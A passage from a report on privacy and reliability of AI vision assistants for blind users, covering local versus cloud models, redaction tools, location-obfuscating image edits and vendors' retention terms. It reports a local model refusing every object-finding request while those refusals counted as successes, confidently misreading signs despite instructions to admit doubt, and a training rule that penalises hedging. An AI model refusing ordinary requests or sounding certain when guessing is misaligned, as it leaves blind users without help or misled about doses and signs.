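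The times in the table run from the end of the question's transcription to the first sound of the answer, so a wearer would wait longer than the table shows with any of the three systems. Li and Yao, who work in China, also reached Gemini through a VPN, a relay that adds distance and delay. *VisionAssist* (Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera, 2026) used the same Gemini model over ordinary Wi-Fi in a phone app for people with low vision and got answers in 2 to 4 seconds on average.

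Qwen-VL-Max is the fairer comparison. In a separate test using frames already stored on the laptop, its answers began after 984 milliseconds, only about 0.3 seconds later than the local model's. In the live test, the cloud model took 1,675 milliseconds to produce its first word, up from 616 in the stored-frame test. The camera plays no part in that step, so the internet connection or Alibaba's service was probably slower that time. Local inference saves a fraction of a second when the network is good. Its larger benefit is more consistent response times, since the wearer rarely faces the seven-second wait that can make a person repeat the question or give up.

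### What the quality scores contain

The gap in quality looks tiny because of how Li and Yao awarded points. The table breaks down the local model's results by task.

| Task | Frames | Average score | Refusals | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of a hazard | 30 | 1.23 | 14 | 0 |
| Find an object | 30 | 1.00 | 30 | 0 |
| Read a sign | 24 | 1.25 | 0 | 9 |
| Decode a QR code | 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4 |
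| Judge the picture's quality | 30 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The published success rate of 89.2% includes refusals and a picture-quality task. When asked to find something, the system refused all 30 times, and each refusal earned a point and counted as a success. It also got full marks for saying whether a picture was too dark or blurred, which is useful but doesn't describe the scene. On the other 90 frames, it gave a usable answer, not counting refusals, only 32 times.

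The cloud models refused to answer nearly as often as the local one, on 36 and 38 of the 120 frames compared with 45. Refusing is often the right thing to do, and the frames or the cautious instructions may explain some of these refusals. But a wearer who asks where the keys are and always hears that the system isn't sure would stop asking.

Sign reading is the task closest to reading the pill bottle, and the model did worse on it than its average score suggests. It read 15 of 24 signs correctly and gave a confident wrong answer for the other nine, or 37.5%. It never said that it could not read a sign, although its instructions told it to do so when in doubt. With only 24 signs, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 57%. Li and Yao did not publish the cloud models' results by task, so it is unknown whether those models read signs better. The prototype's camera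 also captures small print poorly, so a better camera might help.

No one checked whether a second person would have scored the answers the same way, and no blind person took part. Both cloud models were well behind the best on sale by late 2026, so the real gap in quality between local and cloud models is probably larger than a tenth of a point. OpenGlass shows that a laptop can quickly answer questions about a scene without sending the picture anywhere, but it does not show that a blind person could rely on the answers.

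### Putting everything on a phone

*Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable* (Tussa, Heredia and Roy, 2025) describes a 30-gram device that hooks over the ear and holds a camera, microphone, speaker and small battery. An iPhone 14 handles the rest, including speech recognition, a small VLM and the spoken reply, without contacting a server. Typical questions took 2 to 3 seconds in the team's internal tests, which did not measure accuracy.

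Listening for the wake phrase drains the battery more than answering questions does. It draws 80 to 100 milliamps, which would empty the 200-milliamp-hour battery in about two hours. Answering draws four or five times as much but lasts only seconds, so by those figures 50 five-second questions would use about 15% of a charge. Tussa and colleagues therefore designed the device for short sessions. The phone app also has to stay open on the screen for the models to run, which is awkward for a blind person who keeps the phone locked in a pocket.

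Other phones are slower, and the wait varies greatly with the model and software. The table shows how long phones in three 2026 studies took to produce the first word of an answer about a picture.

| Model | Phone | Wait | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionPsy-Nano Flash | iPhone 15 | 0.3 s | Hashmi and colleagues |
| VisionPsy-Nano Flash | Pixel 9 | 6.1 s | Hashmi and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | POCO F6 | 5.3 s | Shekar and colleagues |
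| Qwen3.5-2B | POCO F6 | 18.3 s | Shekar and colleagues |
| SmolVLM-500M | POCO F6 | 20.9 s | Shekar and colleagues |
| Smol-VL-BLV | Samsung A55 | 25.1 s | Choudhary and colleagues |

In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a 500-million-parameter vision-language model to describe scenes for blind people, including distances, directions and hazards. The whole model takes up 442 megabytes.

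The fastest times in the table apply to pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, which is too coarse for most pill labels. Under Hashmi and colleagues' formula, a picture of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels becomes 448 tokens, compared with 64 for the smaller picture. If the wait grows in proportion to the tokens, it would be around 50 seconds on the Pixel and 2 to 4 seconds on the iPhone. Hashmi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two phones largely to how mature each phone's software is, so Android phones may catch up without new hardware.

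Memory is a tighter limit on ordinary phones than on expensive ones. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* that devices with 16 gigabytes had enough memory for six small VLMs. But when Shekar and colleagues tested an 8-gigabyte phone with other apps open, it had less than 3 gigabytes free, and their software blocked a model that needed 2.5 gigabytes from loading. Çalışkan and Sanchez-Riera tried four older VLMs on an 8-gigabyte device. One crashed after an answer or two, another kept replying that it could not identify the image, and the researchers switched to Gemini in the cloud.

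### Heat, battery and blurred photos

A phone stays cool enough when it answers one question, but repeated questions are harder. In Shekar and colleagues' tests, the same model with the same settings slowed from 26 to 15 word fragments a second as the phone warmed up. Yang and colleagues had a two-billion-parameter model work through a five-step task on detailed phone screenshots. Each step took up to 37 seconds, and the phone's outer surface reached about 69°C, far above their 43°C reference. Summarizing a video of 512 small frames brought the surface to 55°C. A live session is more like the video test than a single question, so it would be the hardest use to move off the cloud.

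Battery life seems less of an obstacle for occasional questions. Choudhary and colleagues' model takes 27 seconds to give a complete answer. If a phone draws eight watts during that time, each question uses about 0.3% of a typical 19-watt-hour battery, and 50 questions use about 16%. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found that on small computers with graphics chips, producing the answer used more energy than processing the picture, so short answers should save power as well as the listener's time.

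Accuracy is still the main weakness. Choudhary and colleagues' small model correctly answered 54.5% of questions about text in photos, compared with 81.1% for a model with three billion parameters. Their own training slightly more than doubled the small model's score on a separate reading test, so further improvement may be possible.

None of these phone tests used photos taken by blind people. Choudhary and colleagues trained and tested their scene descriptions on video frames, and Shekar and colleagues used simple drawn shapes and words. sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* reports that Anders Søgaard and colleagues found that the usual tests for such models contain mostly clear pictures taken by sighted people. Blind people's photos are often worse. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with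 blind and low-vision people, needed a separate category for questions that nobody could answer from the photo because it was blurry, too close or missing the relevant part. The small models' published scores therefore probably overstate how well they would serve a blind wearer.

### What a wrong answer costs

The American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 people in 2025, 1,070 of them with disabilities. Its summary, *AI Quagmire*, lists a misread medication label among the mistakes people reported. According to SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026), one participant asked an AI tool how to use a medicine and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day", but the medicine was a tube of cream or something similar for the skin. For another participant, a tool made errors with a tax form that could have led to a seriously wrong return. Most such tools ran on cloud models in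 2025, so switching to a smaller local model would probably make these mistakes more common.

The person with the tube noticed the mistake because creams aren't chewed. If a model reads 5 milligrams as 50, the answer sounds normal, and a blind person has nothing else in the room to check it against. Both participants said they had checked, or would check, with another person. Someone who chose a local model to keep a diagnosis private loses that privacy if they then have to show the bottle to a neighbor.

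Running the model locally makes it easier to double-check an answer, since the wearer can photograph the label five times from different angles without uploading anything. If the answers differ, something is wrong, but matching answers are weaker evidence because the model may misread a smudged digit the same way each time. At 27 seconds per photo, five attempts take more than two minutes.

Training can make the problem worse. Choudhary and colleagues trained their model with an automatic scoring rule that deducted points for hedging phrases such as "appears to be" or "I cannot". The aim was to discourage invented details, but a rule like this can also teach a model to sound sure when it is guessing. For a blind listener, "I can't read the second number" may be the most valuable part of the answer. Developers of local assistants could test for such answers by showing the model unreadable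 labels and counting how often it responds that it can't read them.

### What still leaves a local system

A local model keeps the picture off a company's servers only if the rest of the app doesn't send it there. OpenGlass can log timestamps, questions and answers so that researchers can trace its failures, and Li and Yao recommend turning off raw image storage outside testing. Tussa and colleagues' app keeps transcripts and scene descriptions in encrypted storage on the phone. A phone's automatic backup may copy such files to the cloud unless the developer excludes them.

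Data can also leave the phone as telemetry, the technical information an app sends back to its maker. The phone app in Shekar and colleagues' system reports the phone's memory, storage, speed and temperature to a server, which uses them to choose a suitable model. The server can also send the phone test questions and collect the answers. Those questions come from the researchers, not the user, but a user can't easily confirm that a company uses such a connection only for tests.

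If the app sends the recorded question to an online transcription service, or the finished answer to an online voice generator, the company running that service learns the name of the medicine even though the photo never left the phone. Looking up side effects on the web also reveals the name. Li and Yao ask that the interface clearly indicate when cloud or online speech services are on. For a blind user, that notice needs to be audible.

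The link between camera and computer can also leak pictures. The OpenGlass camera runs a small web server that sends a picture on request. Unless the owner adds a password or encryption, someone else on the same Wi-Fi could request pictures.

Local storage also shifts the remaining risk toward people who can get hold of the wearer's phone. If it is unlocked, a thief, a controlling partner or a police officer may find the photos, questions and answers together. With a cloud service, many of those records would be on a company's servers, where people in the household may not be able to reach them but a court or a hacker might. An app that deletes the photo and the answer after a few minutes avoids most of this risk, but the wearer can't ask follow-up questions the next day.

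### Sending only the hard questions

Hybrid designs try to use the cloud only for questions that need its accuracy. The simplest approach is to divide the work by task. *VisionAId* (2026) describes an Android app for visually impaired people that runs six models on the phone, for jobs such as detecting obstacles and recognizing banknotes, and uses Google's Gemini only to describe scenes and label objects. Each frame took less than 600 milliseconds on an expensive phone and two to three times as long on mid-range ones. Obstacle warnings that run on the phone also keep working where there is no connection, such as in a basement. The wearer can learn once that describing a room sends data off the phone and reading money does not.

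A router decides for each question whether to use the local model or the cloud. *ECVL-ROUTER* (2025) trains a small program, called a classifier, on examples that both a small local model and a large cloud model have answered. A question counts as local if the small model matched the large one or was good enough for the user's needs. It also counts as local if both models failed, since sending it would cost money without improving the answer. For a new question and picture, the classifier estimates the probability that the small model can answer well enough, and the app sends the picture to the cloud when that estimate falls below a threshold.

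The router's threshold affects privacy, even if its designers did not intend it to. A router trained this way considers how difficult a picture is but not how sensitive it is, and for a blind person the two often go together. A soup can with large print stays on the phone, while a pharmacy label with tiny letters on a curved surface, or a handwritten letter from a relative, goes to the cloud. If the company raises the threshold to improve its answers, more pictures leave the phone, and the wearer is told only that the assistant has improved. The router also has to run on the phone, because in the cloud it would have to receive every picture before deciding where to process it.

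A router that sent images to the cloud only when the local model's output signaled uncertainty would have a different problem. The local model in OpenGlass misread nine signs with no such signal, so the router would have kept all nine on the laptop and given the wearer wrong answers.

Before sending a photo, the app could ask a spoken question such as "I can't read this. Send the photo to a cloud service?" This gives the wearer a choice for each picture, unlike accepting the terms once during setup. It works if the question comes up rarely, but somebody who hears it ten times a day will probably start saying yes automatically. The wearer also still doesn't know what else is in the frame. A wearer could instead set fixed rules, for instance that photos of medicines and mail never leave the phone, but a local model would have to recognize those items to apply the rules.

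Even a good router mostly reduces the number of pictures that leave the wearer's devices. A wearer who asks ten questions a day, one of them hard, would send 365 pictures a year instead of 3,650, and those 365 could still be enough to show where the wearer lives. Each picture is normally sent whole. When the question had nothing to do with the private details, software could re-identify 98.9% of faces and recover 80.2% of private text from full pictures, according to *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (2026).

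## Can private details be removed before an image is sent?

Redaction software can cover private details before a picture is sent to a cloud model, usually in four steps. It detects an object that may be private, such as a letter, and outlines it. It then classifies the contents, for instance as a name or a phone number, and covers the chosen parts with a black shape, a blur or a generated background. If the detection step misses a letter, the letter reaches the cloud uncovered.

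Every step of removing private details is harder with blind people's photos, which are often blurred, dark, tilted or cut off. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024) is a collection of 1,028 photos from 26 blind or low-vision people, who were photographing 16 kinds of private object, including bank statements, pill bottles and pregnancy tests. They used props, such as fake credit cards, and placed each kind of object in both the foreground and the background. The collection includes shots that missed the object, since people who can't see the screen often take them.

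### Covering only the risky text

*Beyond Blanket Masking* (Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used these photos to test a system called FiG-Priv. Most of the text on a bank statement is harmless, so FiG-Priv tries to cover only the risky parts. A large vision-language model finds the object, and a smaller program outlines it. The software rotates the object in the image until another model classifies the text as readable. Two text readers then locate the words, and the large model assigns each piece of text to a category, such as account number or date of birth. Finally, the software blacks out text in the risky categories in the original photo.

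The researchers drew the risk scores from 5,906 news stories about identity theft. An existing map of these stories covers 1,718 kinds of information and links two kinds when the exposure of one led to the exposure of the other. The researchers scored each kind with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, starting from the amount of money victims had lost. A detail scores high if thieves often use it to get other damaging details. For example, addresses score high because a thief who knows an address can steal the mail.

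This method measures risk only by financial loss. FiG-Priv's list contains no risky details for a pregnancy test, so the software leaves the test visible, although Stangl's blind interviewees were quite concerned about a result becoming public. FiG-Priv also can't properly handle tattoos, and it works poorly on signatures, barcodes and QR codes.

Two people rated how well private details were covered in each of 168 photos, on a scale where 4 means "mostly proper" and 5 means perfect. Covering the whole object averaged 4.2, and covering all its text averaged 4.0. Covering only the risky text averaged 3.9 but kept 26% more of the image.

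An average rating of 3.9 can hide serious misses, because one exposed account number can matter more than many correctly placed black boxes. FiG-Priv left the name on a credit card visible when only part of the card was in the frame. It missed a name in the body of a letter and put some boxes in the wrong place. In some blurred photos, it missed text that a person could still make out. A wearer would want to know how many photos still exposed at least one risky detail, but the ratings don't measure this.

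### What covering costs depends on the question

Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues asked three fairly small VLMs whether a particular object was in the photo. Some questions were about the private object. Others were about an ordinary household object that the researchers had digitally added, leaving the private object in the background. The table shows how often the models recognized the object they were asked about.

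| Model | Asked about | Photo unchanged | Private object covered | Risky text covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Private object | 81% | 15% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Other object | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 | Private object | 92% | 44% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 | Other object | 85% | 97% | 88% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Private object | 57% | 4% | 44% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Other object | 76% | 82% | 80% |

Covering the private object did not worsen the models' answers when the question was about something else, and may even have improved them by removing a distraction. When the question was about the private object, covering all of it made the photo nearly useless to two of the three models, but covering only the risky text preserved most of the models' ability to recognize the object.

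These results somewhat overstate how much redaction helps. The added objects were the ones the models recognized most confidently, and recognizing a letter is much easier than reading it. The score is also higher for a model that says yes too readily, which may be why Gemma 3 still reported 44% of the private objects after the software had covered them.

The researchers then took real questions that blind people had asked through VizWiz and chose ones that a model could answer without the risky text. They asked the models whether they could answer each question, but did not grade any answers. Selective covering raised this answerability rate by 11% compared with covering the whole object, but the rate stayed below 40% for every kind of object and below 5% for pill bottles.

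Much of the problem was that many photos were too blurred to read even without black boxes. Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues suggest covering the whole object in these photos, because the wearer is unlikely to get an answer anyway. An app could also keep the unreadable photo on the phone and ask the wearer to take another.

### The pill bottle and the envelope

When the wearer at the kitchen table asks about the bottle, the software can black out the envelope and the relative's face without affecting the answer. The model host then does not receive the wearer's name and address on the envelope.

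The bottle is harder, because its label has the wearer's name and perhaps a date of birth next to the name of the drug and the dose. FiG-Priv's results on pill bottles are poor, even though covering only the personal details should leave the answer readable. When asked whether it could read the instructions, the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave "yes" an average probability of 3.5% on unchanged photos and 0.3% after selective covering. When the question was about the kind of medicine, the average fell from 1.2% to 0.01%.

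A large cloud model could probably read more of those labels, but the size of the drop suggests that the black boxes often covered the drug's name or the instructions. FiG-Priv's categories for a pill bottle include "diagnosis" but not the medicine, so the labeling model may have classified drug names as diagnoses, which the software covers.

Sometimes the wearer is asking for the risky detail itself. If two people in the house take medicine, the wearer may want to know whose name is on the bottle. FiG-Priv doesn't use the question when choosing what to cover, so it would hide the name. In the VizWiz count, most questions asked with private pictures depended on the private part.

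Software that considered the wearer's question could leave the name visible when the wearer asks for it and cover it otherwise. It could also crop the photo to the bottle, which would remove the envelope, the relative and the window without working out which of them is private. But it might crop to the wrong object, and the wearer wouldn't be able to see the mistake. If the cloud model reads the label, the host also learns which drug is on the table, whatever else the software removes.

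### The filter may need a server of its own

FiG-Priv uses a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to find the object, read its text and label each piece of text. At four bits per parameter, that model would take up 36 gigabytes, far more than the models phones can run. A single smaller model may not replace it adequately. In the paper's example photos, even GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 located the text less accurately than FiG-Priv, though models have improved since then.

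The system is also slow. In a test on 100 photos, it took 77.5 seconds per photo on average, ranging from 11 seconds to more than ten minutes. Pages full of small details, such as financial reports, took the longest. Murrugarra-LLerena and colleagues say it is not suitable for real-time use. A wearer would wait over a minute on average before the cloud model received the photo, and a live session would be impossible.

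A filter that runs on a server has to receive the uncovered photo. It still helps when the app maker runs the filter and forwards only the covered photo to a separate model host, because the envelope never reaches the host's logs or staff. It helps much less with Meta's glasses, because Meta runs both the app and the model. There, a filter mainly keeps private details from reviewers, but annotators in Nairobi could still see some faces that Meta's software should have blurred.

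A cruder filter that covers every face and document except the object the wearer asked about may suit a phone better, because it would not need to straighten, read or label any text. FiG-Priv's results support this approach, since covering whole objects received the best ratings and did no harm when the question was about something else. The filter would still have to detect faces and documents in blurred, badly framed photos.

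### Choosing a cover and checking it

Wearers might disagree with the software about how to hide a private detail. Das and colleagues compared blurring, pixelation, a solid mask and AI-generated fill based on the surroundings. They explained the filters to participants by comparing them to sounds. Blurring was like a voice on a bad phone line, where you can hear the tone but not the words, and a mask was like the beep over private information in a recording.

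For pictures of identity information, such as a credit card or passport, participants gave blurring a median rating of 7 out of 7, the solid mask 2.5, pixelation 2 and AI filling 1, although only the difference between blurring and pixelation was statistically significant. They rated how much they liked each filter, not how well it prevented recovery. A light blur can leave enough detail for a person or program to recover the text, while a solid mask removes it. A redaction tool should therefore probably put solid masks over numbers and names by default and explain why.

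Covering private details did not make people comfortable sharing pictures with everyone. When participants used their favorite filter on identity pictures, median comfort with sharing rose from 4 to 7 out of 7 for family, but only from 1 to 3 for strangers. Das and colleagues did not ask about sharing with AI companies. Their sessions took an hour for 20 pictures, and nobody would choose a filter that carefully for each question they ask their glasses, so wearers would need to set their preferences once and be able to change them.

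Checking a redaction is harder for blind users than choosing what to hide. ImageAlly, one of the earlier tools that Das and colleagues review, lets a blind person hand the redaction to a trusted sighted person. The helper can check the image properly but also sees the private details, such as a bank statement. Another research team built a redaction tool that works with a screen reader, but its users struggled with unclear feedback and the mental effort required.

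Software could read out what it has covered, for example "one letter and one face". A wearer who remembers leaving two letters on the table would know that something was wrong. But the software can't list an object it failed to detect, so a wearer who has forgotten the second letter wouldn't notice the problem.

### Changing a photo so that a model cannot place it

A photo with every face and document covered can still show the street outside, which may reveal where it was taken. Researchers have developed ways to alter a photo so that a model guesses the location wrong while a person notices little or no change.

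Most of these methods exploit the way a model converts a picture into numbers. Software calculates small pixel changes that push those numbers away from those that match the true location. Commercial models are closed, so the software calculates the changes on open models, and the method depends on the same changes misleading the closed ones too.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *GeoShield*, had GPT-4o describe each photo without mentioning anything geographic. They subtracted the description's numerical representation from the photo's, treated the remainder as geographic information, and altered the pixels to suppress it. Each color value, from 0 to 255, could change by at most 8. GPT-4o placed 17.7% of the original street views within 25 kilometers of their true location, but only 2.9% of the altered ones. For Gemini 2.5, the share fell only from 21.9% to 13.0%. Because GPT-4o writes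 the description, the original photo goes to a model host before it is protected.

Wang and colleagues tried a different method in September 2026. They partly turned the photo into noise, then had a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, rebuild it. At each step they steered the result toward a false location using GeoCLIP, an open model that matches photos to coordinates. The table compares the two methods on photos of California homes with a person visible.

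| Model | Distance | Photo unchanged | GeoShield | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Within 1 km | 19.1% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 | Within 25 km | 59.3% | 48.2% | 33.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Within 1 km | 19.4% | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Within 25 km | 56.8% | 50.9% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Within 1 km | 18.2% | 14.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Within 25 km | 61.1% | 56.1% | 46.4% |

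The newer method hides the neighborhood well but often not the city. In photos taken around homes with nobody in view, GPT-5 still located 63% to within 25 kilometers, down from 78% without the method. The company can often tell the city from the internet connection anyway, so hiding the neighborhood is more useful.

GeoShield did much worse in Wang and colleagues' tests than in its original ones, and newer models don't fully explain the gap. Liu and colleagues reported that GeoShield cut the share of street views that GPT-4.1 located within 25 kilometers from 23.2% to 3.6%. Wang and colleagues tested the same model on about 100 street views and measured a drop from 24.2% to 16.2%. The difference may come partly from image size, since Liu and colleagues had shrunk every picture to 640 by 640 pixels. Whatever the cause, a method's published results may not carry over to the photos that glasses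 take.

The newer method's protection also weakens when photos are processed. After the researchers shrank and compressed a small set of protected photos, as many apps do, Claude Opus 4.5 placed 10% of them within 1 kilometer of their true location, up from none. Software designed to remove the protective changes cut GPT-5's average error from 194 kilometers to 50, compared with 20 for unprotected photos. A company that stores a photo can run such software at any time or wait for a better model, but the photo's protection stays as it was when the wearer sent it.

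Protecting the pictures had little effect on other answers. GPT-5's captions scored 9.83 out of 10 for accuracy on protected pictures and 10 on the originals, and a separate model classified objects equally well in both. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether a model could still read text in the protected pictures, which blind wearers often need. Diffusion models often garble small print when they rebuild a picture, so a label could show the wrong dose. The method also takes 122 seconds per photo on a powerful graphics card, about three times as long as GeoShield.

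### When the protection changes the answer

GeoCloak, from Wu and colleagues, tries to hide where a photo was taken, mainly by editing what the photo shows. One model lists the clues to the location and guesses it. Another erases or replaces the most revealing clues, adding pixel changes where edits are not enough. The two models repeat these steps until the first can no longer name the right country or they reach the limit on rounds.

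GeoCloak gave the strongest protection against newer models. Averaged over 11 combinations of model and method, attackers named the right city for 41.2% of the original photos, 19.7% after GeoShield and 9.9% after GeoCloak. GeoCloak cut the rate from 51.3% to 13.8% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and from 39.5% to 12.2% for GPT-5.4. When the researchers told the models to ignore clues that looked altered, the average for five models rose from 11.1% to 15.9%, still far below the rate for unprotected photos. Two people rated the overall quality of GeoCloak's pictures 4.43 out of 5 and GeoShield's 2.53.

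Those ratings reflect whether a picture looks natural, but a natural-looking picture can still contain false information. In two examples, GeoCloak replaced the Romanian words on a shop's signs with Polish ones and swapped an American highway sign for a Canadian one. Replacing text and erasing objects made up 46% of its edits. If a blind wearer asked what an altered sign said, the cloud model would read out the false version, and the wearer would have no reason to doubt it. GeoCloak is suitable for a blind person posting holiday photos but could be dangerous when they need directions.

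GeoCloak is also too slow and expensive for everyday questions. It takes a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 per photo, so ten questions a day would cost about $1,170 a year. It also needs the photo's true location to tell when a guess is wrong, so in its standard form it gives the companies that run its models both the original photo and the place where the wearer took it.

Running GeoCloak on open models at home avoids this but protects less. On one set of photos, attackers identified the right city 24.1% of the time without GeoCloak, 7.4% with the open version, and 4.0% with the standard version. The open version also uses a 35-billion-parameter model plus a separate image editor. Anyone with the hardware for that could probably run a capable vision-language model at home and would not need to send the photo.

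## What do retention limits and training opt-outs achieve?

Redaction can hide an envelope in the background, but a wearer who needs a pill label read still has to send a photo of the label. The photo's privacy then depends largely on what the companies holding it have promised to do with it.

Companies make four similar-sounding promises about users' photos. The strictest is to delete a photo as soon as the model has answered. A company may instead promise to delete it after a stated period, such as 30 days. It may promise not to train models on the photo, or promise that no person will look at it.

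Most of these promises don't imply the others. If a company promises only not to train on the pill bottle photo, it can still keep the photo for years, and an employee investigating abuse can open it. If it promises only to delete the photo after a day, it can still train a model on the photo that afternoon. Not storing the photo gives the most protection, because later review, training and theft all require a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this to some business customers as zero data retention, but both make exceptions.

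### The terms now

App makers usually reach a model through its host's developer interface, whose terms then apply to their users' pictures. The table compares those terms with those of the companies that wearers deal with directly. The main sources are OpenAI's data controls page, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and Meta's voice notice. The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Meta's help page says about images. Google's terms are the 2025 versions, and the others, except Envision's, were current in 2026.

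| Service | Storage | Training | Human review and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta glasses, images sent to Meta AI | Yes, unless the wearer turns it off | Yes, unless storage is off | Contractors may look unless storage is off. Text descriptions of images fall outside the setting. |
| Meta glasses, voice | Up to one year | Yes | Trained reviewers may listen. Meta deletes accidental recordings within 90 days of detecting them. |
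| Be My Eyes | None at the AI provider; Be My Eyes itself stores images | None by the AI provider | Users can ask Be My Eyes to delete their data. |
| Envision's Ally | Unclear, since the main policy dates from 2021 | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI developer interface | Up to 30 days for abuse checks, or none with approved zero retention | No, unless the developer opts in | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review, even under zero retention. |
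| Google developer services | Google Cloud may log prompts that its abuse checks flag | Paid: no. Free: yes | Free: people may read inputs and outputs. |
| Anthropic developer interface | None by default for most models, 30 days for the Fable and Mythos 5 series | No, without the customer's permission | Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years. |

The Google row matters most for small or experimental apps. Google separates data sent through its free service from the developer's account before reviewers see it, but still tells developers not to submit personal information. Someone building a free label reader for blind users would find that rule nearly impossible to follow. Google does not use what paying customers send to improve its products, and it uses the prompts it logs after an abuse alert only to investigate the suspected violation.

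Some data is also kept under zero retention. OpenAI may keep an encrypted prompt cache on its servers for up to 24 hours. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check requests for misuse. The scan for child abuse images is hard to object to, but it could mistakenly flag a photo that a blind parent sends to ask about a toddler's rash, and a stranger would then look at the picture.

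What retention limits achieve depends largely on how the app maker builds the app. By default, OpenAI keeps nothing from its transcription service, but it keeps logs of what an app sends to its speech generator for up to 30 days. If an app uses both, OpenAI would have no log of the wearer's recorded question but could keep the answer, including any drug name in it, for up to 30 days. If the app keeps conversations in OpenAI's storage to allow follow-up questions, they stay there until somebody deletes them.

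App makers must apply for zero retention, and it is hardest to get for the best models. Anthropic requires 30 days of storage for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable public model, unless it expressly authorizes an exception. A developer who wants fewer misread labels may therefore have to accept a month of storage. OpenAI is trying to avoid that trade-off with a system it began testing in August 2026, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers who use it must set up storage under their own control, so some of the data may move to the app maker instead of being deleted.

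Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days, while its newer developer page says conversations are not retained by default. Both can be true if 30 days is a maximum, but an app maker that copied the newer wording into its own privacy policy might promise users too much.

### Meta's changes since 2025

Meta has changed its terms in both directions within 18 months. Wearers could once refuse to let Meta use their voice recordings for training, according to PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice recorded*. On 29 April 2025, Meta emailed owners of its Ray-Ban glasses to say it was ending that option, PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* reports. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* quotes the email, which said that Meta AI could now use the camera unless the owner turned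 off the "Hey Meta" wake phrase, and that Meta would store voice recordings with no option to refuse.

Owners could still limit this by deleting saved recordings by hand or turning off voice control altogether, according to The Decoder's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses now record your voice by default*. Turning off voice control would be a bigger loss for blind owners than for sighted ones, because asking questions aloud is the main reason blind owners wear the glasses.

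Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (August 2026) still described the images sent to Meta AI as stored and open to review by contractors. Owners could refuse voice storage in the European Union but not in the United States. Engadget singled out blind users as particularly exposed and suggested not using the AI features on documents with personal details. Following that advice would keep blind users from reading their mail with the glasses.

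Meta introduced the opt-out for images on 24 September 2026, about seven months after the newspapers' investigation of the annotators in Nairobi. According to The News International, when the setting "Store visual data from AI experiences" is off, Meta does not store, train on or let people view the pictures that Meta AI takes to answer questions. The only loss Meta mentions is that visual reminders may work less well, so a blind wearer probably gives up little by turning storage off.

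The opt-out is not retroactive. Someone who had sent Meta AI 20 pictures a day since 1 January would have sent about 5,300 before the opt-out existed, and all of them would stay under the old terms even after that person turned storage off.

It also leaves out voice interactions and the text descriptions the AI writes about each picture. For a blind wearer, the descriptions may be the most sensitive data. If a picture shows a bottle of metformin and the description names the drug, deleting the picture protects very little.

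A wearer could easily miss that privacy on Meta's glasses depends on four separate controls. Komando (2026), in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*, explains how to find the image setting and warns that wearers have to delete voice recordings separately. A third control governs cloud media, an optional service that some features need, such as sending a photo by voice. Meta promises in *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses* to delete those copies after 30 days. The fourth covers "Additional Data", from which Meta excludes photos and videos. The last two are both under "Glasses privacy" in the phone app, while the image setting is somewhere else.

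### What a shorter period changes

For illustration, suppose a wearer sends 20 images a day and the company deletes each one when its retention period ends. The company then holds 600 images (20 × 30) at any time with a 30-day period, 7,300 with a one-year period, and none with zero retention. If 4% of the images contain private content, as in the VizWiz photos that came with a question, 24 of the 600 images and 292 of the 7,300 do.

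| Retention period | Images held on any day | Private images among them | Images a thief gets with 180 days of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Up to 3,600, if the thief can copy images as they arrive |
| 30 days | 600 | 24 | 4,200 |
| One year | 7,300 | 292 | 10,900 |

A thief who copies the database once, or a court that demands whatever the company holds, gets one twelfth as much under the 30-day rule as under the one-year rule. The shorter period cuts the total by only about 60% for someone who stays in the system for six months (last column), because retention limits don't stop them from collecting every new image as it arrives.

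Even 600 images can reveal a lot. A 30-day limit would still retain the month of harmless pictures that gave away a wearer's home, bus route and clinic visits. Cutting retention from a year to a month mostly removes images of older events, such as a pregnancy test from last winter, and leaves the wearer's current routine visible.

Shortening the retention period doesn't reduce the chance of human review if the company picks images for review on arrival. If it picks one image in 1,000, the chance that a reviewer sees at least one of the year's 7,300 is 1 − 0.999⁷³⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, whether the company keeps images for 30 days or a year. Only a promise about human review, or a rule against copying images for review, would lower that chance. Meta's image setting is valuable mainly because it ends human review as well as storage.

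Zero retention can also destroy evidence that a wearer may want later. If the glasses misread a dose, for example, the wearer might need the photo and the answer to find out what went wrong or to complain, but both are gone if only the company had a copy. An app could save the exchange on the phone instead, though anyone who can unlock the phone could then read it.

### How deleted pictures can survive

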